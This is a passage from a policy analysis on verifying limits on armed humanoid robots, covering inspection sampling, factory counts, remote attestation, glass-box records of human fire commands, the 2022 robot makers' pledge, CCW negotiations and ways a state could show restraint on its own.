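The figures in the table hold only if the declaration is complete and inspectors always recognise a converted robot. An incomplete declaration is the greater danger, because sampling the declared stock cannot find, say, 5,000 armed robots that an army keeps in an undeclared depot. Baker reports that nuclear inspectors had this problem. An early IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The IAEA later gained more power to investigate undeclared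 sites, and national intelligence agencies give it tips about where to look.

The number of checks needed also depends on how reliably inspectors recognize a converted robot. If they spot only half of the converted robots they examine, they need 119 checks instead of 59, and 598 instead of 299. If they wrongly flag one in every hundred unconverted robots, 299 checks of an honest country's stock will produce about three false alarms, each of which would need a second examination before anyone made an accusation.

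The checks must also be random and made at short notice. An owner with two days' warning could remove a gun mount or move the robot, so inspectors would have to choose the robot themselves, by serial number, and arrive within hours.

Governments cannot calculate whether they should look for 5% or 1%. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar choice in early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

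### Factory output and key parts

Robots are easier to count before they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using private financial data and occasional inspections. They propose this to give early warning of automation, not to control arms. They think it is highly feasible and could be ready in one to two years, because robots that transform an economy would be widespread. They expect a secret robotics programme to be harder to monitor, so their estimate is weak evidence that monitoring would work on an army trying to hide its robots.

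Inspectors could count robots at the factory gate, as they have counted missiles, and compare the total with owners' declarations. They could also track parts. The robot Alex has 29 joints, so 20,000 similar robots would need about 580,000 actuators. If manufacturers shipped that many actuators but owners declared only 19,000 robots, the 29,000 unexplained actuators might be in 1,000 hidden robots, or customers might have bought them as spares or for other equipment. Ordinary commercial records might contain an error of that size, which is 5% of the total. Tracking parts would therefore be better at finding a large secret production line than a small one.

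Production records could reveal costs, customers and faults, as well as how fast a country could mobilise. Daley warns of a similar problem in monitoring AI data centres, where records of chip availability could expose weak points in a country's computing industry. He asks for "filterability", which means that a monitoring system is designed to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and that the inspected country can check what information leaves. A gate counter that reported only the weekly number of robots would come close to this, unlike free access to the company's accounts.

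A production limit also takes effect slowly, because it doesn't remove existing robots. But a country that abandoned the limit would need time to expand its force. At 2,000 robots a month, adding 20,000 would take ten months.

### Onboard computing and remote attestation

A treaty might cap the processing power of civilian robots so that they could not run advanced combat software. An inspector could open the robot, identify its processors and measure their speed, though the manufacturer might worry about exposing the rest of the design. But the cap would be easy to get around. A mechanic could probably replace a circuit board within an hour, or the army could run the software on a nearby computer and send commands by radio. A teleoperated robot needs little onboard computing. The cap would also make civilian robots worse, because they use the same processors for vision and balance.

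Checking which software a robot runs would leave its useful hardware alone. In remote attestation, a device uses cryptography to prove to an outsider what software it is running. Scher and Thiergart explain the main building blocks, and a check on a humanoid might combine them like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a security chip into the robot. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and inspectors hold the matching public key.
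2. As the robot starts, the security chip computes a hash of its software. A hash is a short code derived from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.
3. The inspectors' computer sends the robot a new random number.
4. The security chip signs the random number and the hash with its private key, and the robot returns the result.
5. The inspectors' computer uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip, then compares the hash with those of approved programs. The random number rules out a recording of an old answer.

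A correct answer shows that the robot was running approved software when it started, but it does not restrict what the owner loads later. Someone could restart the robot with a combat program a minute after the check, and the earlier answer would still be genuine.

Inspectors could repeat the check every hour, so they would quickly notice a change unless the owner disconnected the robot. One robot that stops responding may just have a flat battery, but if 20,000 stopped responding in the same week, a neighbouring country would have good reason to worry. That warning would still come only after the conversion had begun.

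A matching hash also does not show that an approved program is harmless. Someone has to examine the robot's neural network first, and repeat the work whenever the manufacturer improves the network. If a company updates its fleet every week, inspectors could approve programs they barely understand.

The private key is another weak point. An army that extracted it from a robot could fake the robot's answers with an ordinary computer. Many companies rely on similar security features to stop thieves and hackers, but a government that owned the robot could spend months taking it apart in a laboratory.

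Aarne and Petrie discuss extending such hardware checks to drones and other physical machines. They acknowledge that a state could stop cooperating at any time, and in a war might replace the restricted chip with an unrestricted one. They add that a chip can hardly tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. A robot's computer would have the same difficulty distinguishing a crate of tins from a crate of ammunition.

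Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that would block forbidden programs. These would make a promise harder to break, but governments would fear that a rival had hidden a way to disable their robots. One answer is to install two security processors, one from each side, and require approval from both. This could protect the owner from a foreign back door, but the owner could still remove both processors. Aarne and Petrie call applying these ideas to military machines quite speculative.

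### Training for combat tasks

To check a ban on training robots for combat, inspectors would have to find out what companies and armies were teaching their robots. They might look for mock buildings, firing ranges and teams recording demonstrations with weapons. They could also examine the records of large training runs in data centres.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could agree to filter particularly dangerous knowledge out of AI training data. They think filtering would be fairly easy but checking that it was done would be harder. Inspectors might repeat part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trusted and see whether they got the same result. They would need the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

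Small training runs are the bigger problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. An army could start with a commercial robotics model and add a skill such as firing from a doorway, which should take much less computing than training the original model.

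*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers other facts that could help inspectors, including that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the most capable systems. These facts are less useful for robots if an army only has to adapt published methods.

Outdoor tests are easier to detect. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal on a large scale. Simulation could reduce outdoor testing, but an army would be reckless to deploy armed humanoids in streets without first testing them there.

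A ban on training is also the easiest limit to reverse once an army has the software, because the army could install the finished program on thousands of robots in hours. Deleting the program would reassure nobody, since the army could keep a copy on a small drive.

### Proving that a human ordered an attack

Gubrud and Altmann wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons while allowing remotely controlled ones. They recognised that switching between the two could be as simple as changing a software setting, and that inspectors could almost never prove that a weapon had no autonomous setting. They therefore proposed checking whether a human had ordered each attack.

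Suppose an operator tells a robot to fire. The control console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the command, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record. A tamper-proof device on the console stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design is public. A second glass box on the robot logs when the weapon fires. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the robot's glass box to show that the console and the robot were in contact.

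Inspectors collect the contents of the glass boxes on regular visits. If someone later suspects that a robot acted alone, the army has to produce its record of the incident. If anyone has altered the record, its hash will not match the one the inspectors collected. If the record shows that the robot fired before the command, the command cannot have caused the shot.

The system would reveal very little in normal use, since a rival cannot learn anything about the attack from a hash. In a dispute, the army might have to show part of the record, including what its sensors could see. That would be awkward, but it would reveal much less than letting foreigners read all of its software.

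A follow-up article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), suggested adding random checks of the records to investigations of suspicious attacks. If 1% of shots were fired without a human command, 299 random checks would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors would have to choose from the shots logged by the robots, because a shot fired without a human command would not appear in a list of commands from the consoles.

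A valid record shows that someone gave a command but not whether they thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. But an exhausted operator could approve each target within a second and still leave a complete set of valid hashes.

The system would also miss any robot the army had not registered. If a humanoid held an ordinary rifle, the rifle would have no electronic connection to the glass box, so the box might have to detect shots from their sound or recoil. A soldier firing nearby could confuse it.

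An army could switch its robots to autonomous fire in seconds, and inspectors would learn of it only after an attack. The threat of exposure might still deter a government that cares about its reputation, but it would do less to deter one about to start a war. It also would not limit the number of robots under human control. Gubrud and Altmann describe the proposal as a conceptual sketch, so its costs and resistance to tampering remain open questions.

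### What carries over from research on AI agreements

Researchers have recently put much more work into verifying limits on advanced AI than limits on robots. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of computing
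- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They conclude that the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Data centres suit the technical methods because they contain thousands of chips in one place, use a lot of electricity and exchange huge amounts of data. A humanoid runs its software on a few local chips, and its power use varies with every step. Measuring that power use would not show whether the robot was carrying flour or ammunition. Baker and colleagues also warn that small-scale AI use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

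*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Its own approach assumes that governments gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Civilian robots could not be gathered this way and still be useful, because they have to work in places like warehouses, farms and hospitals.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is another idea that works only in data centres. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer questions with it, so slow connections could prevent training while still allowing the model to be used. A robot with all its software on board does not need these connections, so slowing them would not limit it.

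Checks on a chip's location are easier to adapt to robots. A chip can reply to servers around the world, and the time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. This might show that a civilian robot had left its home region for a border. An army would be unlikely to accept such checks on military robots, because an enemy could use them to find the robots.

Whistleblowers and interviews may be the most useful methods to borrow. Arming 20,000 robots would involve mechanics, drivers, programmers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But these methods work less well when few people know about the work or when those people are loyal. A team of 50 preparing software in a military laboratory could keep a secret much better than a network of workshops.

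### Why agreements can weaken with time

An agreement can also become harder to verify even if neither side breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of advanced AI while their computing power keeps growing. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development later in the pause, it can catch up faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years.

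The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, which happens after 18.9 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The payoffs and costs are assumptions, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

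Robot agreements would have a similar problem if civilian fleets kept growing or workshops learned to convert them faster. In Gan's formula, the detection rate needed to deter violations is inversely proportional to the time available, so if that time fell from 20 weeks to four, inspectors would need five times the detection rate.

In the model, countries can also be deterred from cheating even when it would probably succeed. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough, because a country that cheats risks losing the benefits of cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, more than four times what the countries in the example would pay for. A government that feared its rival was reckless might therefore refuse the agreement, even if it would deter a cautious rival.

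### Methods that inspectors have already used

Baker found no known major failure in the most thorough verification systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests. These systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, however, and other violations may have gone undetected. Each system followed a weaker one, so governments could start with modest checks on robots and add to them.

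| Method | Experience so far | Main difficulty with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and unique identifiers | Nuclear arms control | Many more owners and locations |
| Counting at factory gates | A Soviet missile factory | Small or hidden workshops |
| Short-notice inspections | Nuclear arms control | Access to private buildings, and labour |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Long-established, with uncertain results | Small teams may keep secrets |
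| Remote attestation | Related features in commercial devices | The owner can disconnect or alter the robot |
| Repeating part of a training run | Proposal | Secret data, and small runs that go unnoticed |
| Glass boxes for attacks | Proposal | Unregistered robots and separate rifles |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about AI chips. It says physical inspection is usable today but labour-intensive, and that inspectors cannot watch continuously. It also cites research which found that the most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking hardware samples apart and monitoring continuously for deception, was not yet feasible. A robot treaty starting soon would need to rely mainly on methods from the top four rows.

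### A worked package of limits

Detection helps only if it leaves time to respond. Daley points out that if a government finds a banned AI model after its developer has trained and copied it, the government learns of the violation too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. The same is true of detecting a robot force that is already at the border.

Consider again a country with 20,000 civilian humanoids strong enough for military work and a neighbour that needs ten weeks to raise an adequate defence. Suppose the robots have clumsy hands and cannot fight without gun mounts. The neighbour's existing forces could stop 5,000 armed robots but no more. The two countries agree on the following limits, with all numbers invented:

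- Owners declare and tag every robot that can carry at least 15 kilograms.
- The army may have 1,000 armed robots.
- Factories may have the capacity to make 250 gun mounts a week, with inspectors at their gates, and nobody may stockpile spares.
- Inspectors examine 60 randomly chosen civilian robots each week at a few hours' notice, and can demand access to suspicious sites.
- A country must give a year's notice before leaving, and the limits apply until the year ends.

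If the country starts converting civilian robots at 250 a week, 1.25% of them have mounts after the first week, and that week's sixty checks have a 47% chance of finding none. The chance that inspectors have missed every converted robot falls to about 10% by the end of the second week and about 1% by the end of the third. The neighbour might then need two more weeks to confirm the finding and decide what to do, and another ten to prepare its defence.

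The table compares this with two cases in which the treaty has the same inspections but does not limit gun mounts. The last column includes the army's 1,000 permitted robots.

| Conversion rate | Time to detect | Time until the defence is ready | Armed robots by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a week, using stored mounts | 1 week | 13 weeks | 21,000 |
| 1,000 a week, using new mounts | 1 week | 13 weeks | 14,000 |
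| 250 a week, under the full package | 3 weeks | 15 weeks | 4,750 |

Only the full package keeps the force below 5,000. Inspectors detect the fastest conversion almost at once, but all 20,000 civilian robots are armed by the fourth week, long before the neighbour is ready. Doubling the number of inspections would hardly help. The limit on gun mounts helps most because it slows the conversion.

The inspections would need few teams. If a team can reach and examine two robots a day, or ten in a working week, six teams could do the routine sampling. By comparison, visiting 100,000 workplaces once a year would take 400 teams.

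The package is vulnerable to a secret stock of gun mounts. A hidden workshop making 250 a week could produce 20,000 in 80 weeks, and random checks of robots would find nothing while the mounts were in storage. The army could then fit them all in four weeks. Inspectors would have to find out about the workshop through intelligence, an informant or unexplained purchases of parts. Eighty weeks would give inspectors many chances, but a country that could hide several workshops would need much less time.

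Better hands would be a more serious problem, because the army could then arm the robots with rifles it already had. The neighbour could restore its safety margin by insisting on a cap of 4,000 strong civilian robots, so that it would face at most 5,000 including the army's 1,000. But the other country would have to give up 16,000 machines that were doing useful work.

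## Pledges and negotiations on armed robots

No government has publicly offered limits as strict as those. Efforts at restraint so far consist of a letter from six robot makers, some national policies, and talks in Geneva about weapons that choose their own targets. None of these gives outsiders a way to check compliance.

### What six robot makers promised

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter. Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) prints it in full. The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation.

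According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the companies wrote the letter together after much debate about how their technology might harm society. The letter mentions a more immediate cause: a few people had publicised homemade armed robots. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep their robots unarmed, because they hoped to sell them for homes and workplaces.

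The promise covers weapons but not other military work, so a signatory could sell an army a humanoid to carry ammunition without breaking it. The signatories also wrote that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves. They probably meant missiles, bomb-disposal robots and similar equipment, but a company could cite the sentence to defend selling an army a design that already existed in 2022.

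The pledge covers only the six companies that signed it. Boston Dynamics signed, but its owner, Hyundai, did not, and Hyundai's group includes the tank maker Hyundai Rotem. Foundation Future Industries, which markets its Phantom humanoid for combat, and the Chinese arms maker Norinco did not sign either. Open Robotics signed, but it is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software that anyone can download, including an arms company.

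Nobody checks whether the signatories comply, and the letter provides for no auditor or penalty. The signatories conceded that their commitment was not enough by itself and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. Fear of a bad reputation might deter a company from arming its robots for a private customer, but it would probably matter much less if the company's own government demanded armed robots in a war.

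### Armed robot dogs since the letter

Less than two months later, an update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) described a Chinese company's video of a drone setting down a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. Armies soon tried similar machines. In 2023, US Marines in California test-fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot that observers identified as a Unitree Go1, a cheap commercial model. If they were right, the Marines had armed a robot whose Chinese manufacturer had promised not to support its weaponization.

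In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle during Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it looked like a Unitree robot, but Unitree has denied selling robots to the Chinese military. Video can help identify a robot's body, but it cannot show who sold the robot, who fitted the rifle or whether the manufacturer knew. An army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer. Serial numbers and sales records might settle the question, but nobody has published them.

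Many armed robot dogs come from companies that did not sign the pledge. One is Ghost Robotics, an American company whose four-legged robot the US Army has tested with a rifle. The "robot wolves" in Norinco's December 2026 film also come from a company that did not sign. Armed robots could therefore become common even if all six signatories kept their word.

A stronger pledge might require manufacturers to record every buyer and stop updating any robot that is found armed. This could hamper a militia that depends on the manufacturer's software. It would do less to stop an army that had replaced that software with its own, as an army would need to do before relying on the robots in a war.

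### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In negotiations, governments have focused on robots' autonomy rather than their physical form. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, failed to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022.

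The experts later received a more specific task, to agree on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. They met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and reached consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The UN General Assembly had urged them, in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to finish this work "with a view to future negotiations".

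States made concessions to reach consensus. A week later, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that the text had lost much of its substance in the final hours. Austria and Stop Killer Robots both wanted a stronger result. Switzerland and Panama, which also favour a treaty, said that important elements were missing.

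Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". They accepted "elaborate" instead, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

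The experts now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding agreement remained possible, according to Anews. The 2021 conference also used the word "elaborate", but only about possible measures. Five years later, governments have agreed to work on an instrument. That is progress, but it is slow compared with the two to three years humanoids took to go from a conference topic to a Norinco prototype.

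States that want a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto. Supporters could also organise their own talks, as supporters of the landmine ban did. But a treaty without the countries that make most of the robots would have the same weakness as that ban, which five of Russia's neighbours have left. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the convention.

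### Which robots the draft rules would cover

The draft rules would apply to some general-purpose robots, but they do not limit how many a country may have. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A humanoid robot with a gun could meet this description as easily as a drone could.

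The experts later refined the wording. Shortly before they adopted their report, their chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depended on what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript of that session, he added that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A government therefore could not exempt an armed general-purpose humanoid by pointing out that its manufacturer had designed it for warehouses.

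The table applies this reading to several kinds of robot. The last column shows the effect of an extra ban that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). This ban would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or react to their presence.

| Robot | Would the rules on autonomous weapons apply? | Would the Red Cross's extra ban apply? |
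|---|---|---|
| Unarmed warehouse humanoid | No, because it has no weapon | No |
| Armed humanoid that can fire only when a person orders each shot | No | No |
| Armed humanoid with both remote and autonomous firing modes | Probably, because it is capable of autonomous attack | Yes, if its autonomous mode targets people |
| Armed humanoid that searches a building and shoots people on its own | Yes, but they would not ban it outright if it could comply with the laws of war | Yes |
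| Armed robot that attacks only tanks on its own | Yes, with the same condition | No, unless people can also trigger it |

An army could therefore own 100,000 remotely controlled humanoids with rifles without coming under the rules. It might also store autonomous targeting software and install it when a war began, and it is unclear whether the robots would count as "capable" of autonomous attack before then. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a robot that picks up a rifle, because the December draft requires the weapon and the other components to be "functionally integrated".

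The most important gap for robots that change jobs through software is the review of updates. A robot could pass a review as a remotely controlled sentry and become autonomous after the next update. The December draft said states should ensure the review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. After the experts adopted their report, the United States said the experts had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements.

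The experts also dropped a paragraph on making and stockpiling weapons. The December version would have required states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Even the December version would have done little to prevent a precautionary build-up, because states could still have stockpiled any robots they thought they could use lawfully.

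The Red Cross's proposed ban would affect humanoids more than most other weapons. Much of what a humanoid soldier might do better than a drone, such as searching rooms or guarding a doorway, involves deciding whether to shoot people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, partly because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers. Under the ban, armies could still use humanoids under human control, but they would lose one way to run a large robot force with few operators. The Red Cross was still calling for this ban after the November conference.

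It also calls for autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Its example of an object this would exclude is a civilian bus that briefly carries troops and then returns to normal service. A warehouse humanoid that spent a week loading shells would be in a similar position. The rule would help protect civilian robots from mistaken attacks, but it would also give armies a reason to keep their supply robots looking civilian.

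Neither proposal would cover domestic security, because the convention applies only to armed conflict. The Red Cross warns that police and other security forces might use autonomous weapons once armies have developed them. A ruler could buy armed robots to guard the palace against a coup without breaking the convention's rules.

### Who would check

The December draft leaves all checking to the state that owns the weapon. Under the draft, states should test their weapons, review whether their use would be lawful, train operators and investigate possible violations. They may share their practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft does not provide for foreign inspectors or require the tamper-proof records of human commands that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

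France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the contents of the adopted report, according to the automatic transcript of the September preparatory meeting. The phrase may refer to national tests and reviews rather than checks by other countries. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Verification methods that depend on examining a robot's software would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

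These national checks could still prevent accidents. An army that tests its robots in realistic street conditions is less likely to deploy one that mistakes a shopkeeper for a soldier. But a neighbouring country would have to take the results on trust, so the checks would do little to ease its fear of a surprise attack.

### American, Chinese and Russian positions

The United States has the most detailed public policy of the three, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against objects such as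 incoming missiles, but an autonomous humanoid designed to shoot people would need both reviews.

The Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomous weapons and checks its own compliance with it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the required reviews in cases of urgent military need, and a later administration can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive also does not limit the number of robots. Still, because it is public, rivals can learn from it who must approve a weapon and what they must consider.

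In Geneva the American delegation praised the experts' work on defining autonomous weapons and explaining human control. It wanted further talks, with more time, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Reuters reports that Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. A reasonable argument for this position is that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and a detailed treaty could go out of date quickly. But voluntary exchanges let each state decide what to reveal.

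Russia takes a similar view with fewer concessions. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could do much to reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also insists that these talks belong in the convention, where it can block any result it dislikes.

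China supports a legal ban, but a narrow one. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that China supported banning only the use of autonomous weapons. Such a ban would let states keep developing and storing them. In a 2022 working paper, China described the weapons it found unacceptable as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a robot with a working off switch.

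In a short statement at the September meeting, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. Press accounts do not name China among the states that opposed binding negotiations in November, but this does not show that China would have accepted them.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration is not binding, and its principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not. The United States therefore changed its position, refusing to sign a text that would have committed it to little.

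### How one state could show restraint alone

A government that can reassure its rivals by itself does not have to wait for a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals if it were about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival might otherwise start a preventive war, attacking early to avoid being at America's mercy later. The paper explores whether a believable promise not to exploit the advantage could make such a war less likely, but does not claim that this is necessarily the best option.

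Pledges to limit armed robots face two main difficulties. One is the power shift problem, in which a country may keep a promise while it is weak but break it once it is strong, because it then has more to gain. The other is the type shift problem, in which a peaceful government changes its mind or loses power to a more aggressive one. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is vulnerable to both, since a future defence secretary could rewrite it once the robots worked well.

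The power shift problem should be easier to manage with robots than with the AI that Patell and Guest discuss. That AI might let one country dominate all the others, so almost no penalty would be large enough to outweigh the temptation. A humanoid force might help a country seize a city or an island, which would be a large gain, but its government could lose more through sanctions, lost trade and a long war. A smaller penalty could therefore make the government's promise believable.

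A promise may also be useful even if it raises a rival's confidence only slightly. In the assurance game described earlier, a country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint. If it is 60% sure, a measure that raises its confidence to 70% changes its decision, but a rise from 30% to 40% would not.

Patell and Guest argue that an upfront sacrifice does not prove peaceful intentions, because an aggressor would make the same sacrifice to gain time. For example, a government might scrap 500 armed robots in front of journalists while planning to convert 20,000 civilian ones. Giving up something that an attack requires would be more convincing. For an invasion of an island, that might mean the landing ships rather than the robots.

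A public promise restrains a leader if voters would punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. They suggest supporting such promises with laws, procedures and rules built into AI systems. For instance, a robot's AI could be trained not to carry a weapon across a border. But they note that people with access to a model can cheaply undo this kind of training, and an army that owned the robots would have that access.

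Patell and Guest also propose an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the country breaks its promise. If a government would gain $5 billion by using its robots to seize a disputed region, and had a 50% chance of losing its deposit for doing so, the deposit would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. The government could also wait to attack until it got the deposit back, so they suggest choosing something that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner still uses it. Their example is AI chips that are kept in another country but that the United States can use remotely.

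A country with military robots could instead deposit gun mounts in a neutral state. If the robots had clumsy hands and could not fight without mounts, and the country deposited its 20,000 spares, replacing them at 250 a week would take 80 weeks. This would slow an attack as well as penalise one. However, the neutral state would have to return the mounts quickly if the owner came under attack, and in a confused border clash it might not know who had fired first.

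Patell and Guest's "active shields" are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as working only in a certain area. A robot version might be a sentry that switches itself off outside its own country. Its owner could remove the location limit or feed the robot a false location, so a sentry that has to stay plugged into the mains would be more convincing. Neither design would reassure Taiwan, because China regards the island as part of its territory and would presumably include it in the permitted area.

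Patell and Guest's suggestions about Congress are easier to put into practice. They discuss a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress before significant combat "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. They point out that an attack with new AI weapons might involve no soldiers. A president could similarly argue that such a law did not cover an assault by robots that contractors operated from another country. In 2011, the Obama administration made a comparable argument that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the existing war powers law.

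Congress could close that gap by requiring a vote before the United States sends armed robots into another country, even if no soldiers go with them. Foreign governments could read the law and watch the debate, and a president who ignored it would risk a fight with Congress. The law would not prevent secret operations, and a later Congress could repeal it. China could not easily offer the same reassurance, because its legislature does not vote against its leaders' decisions to use force.
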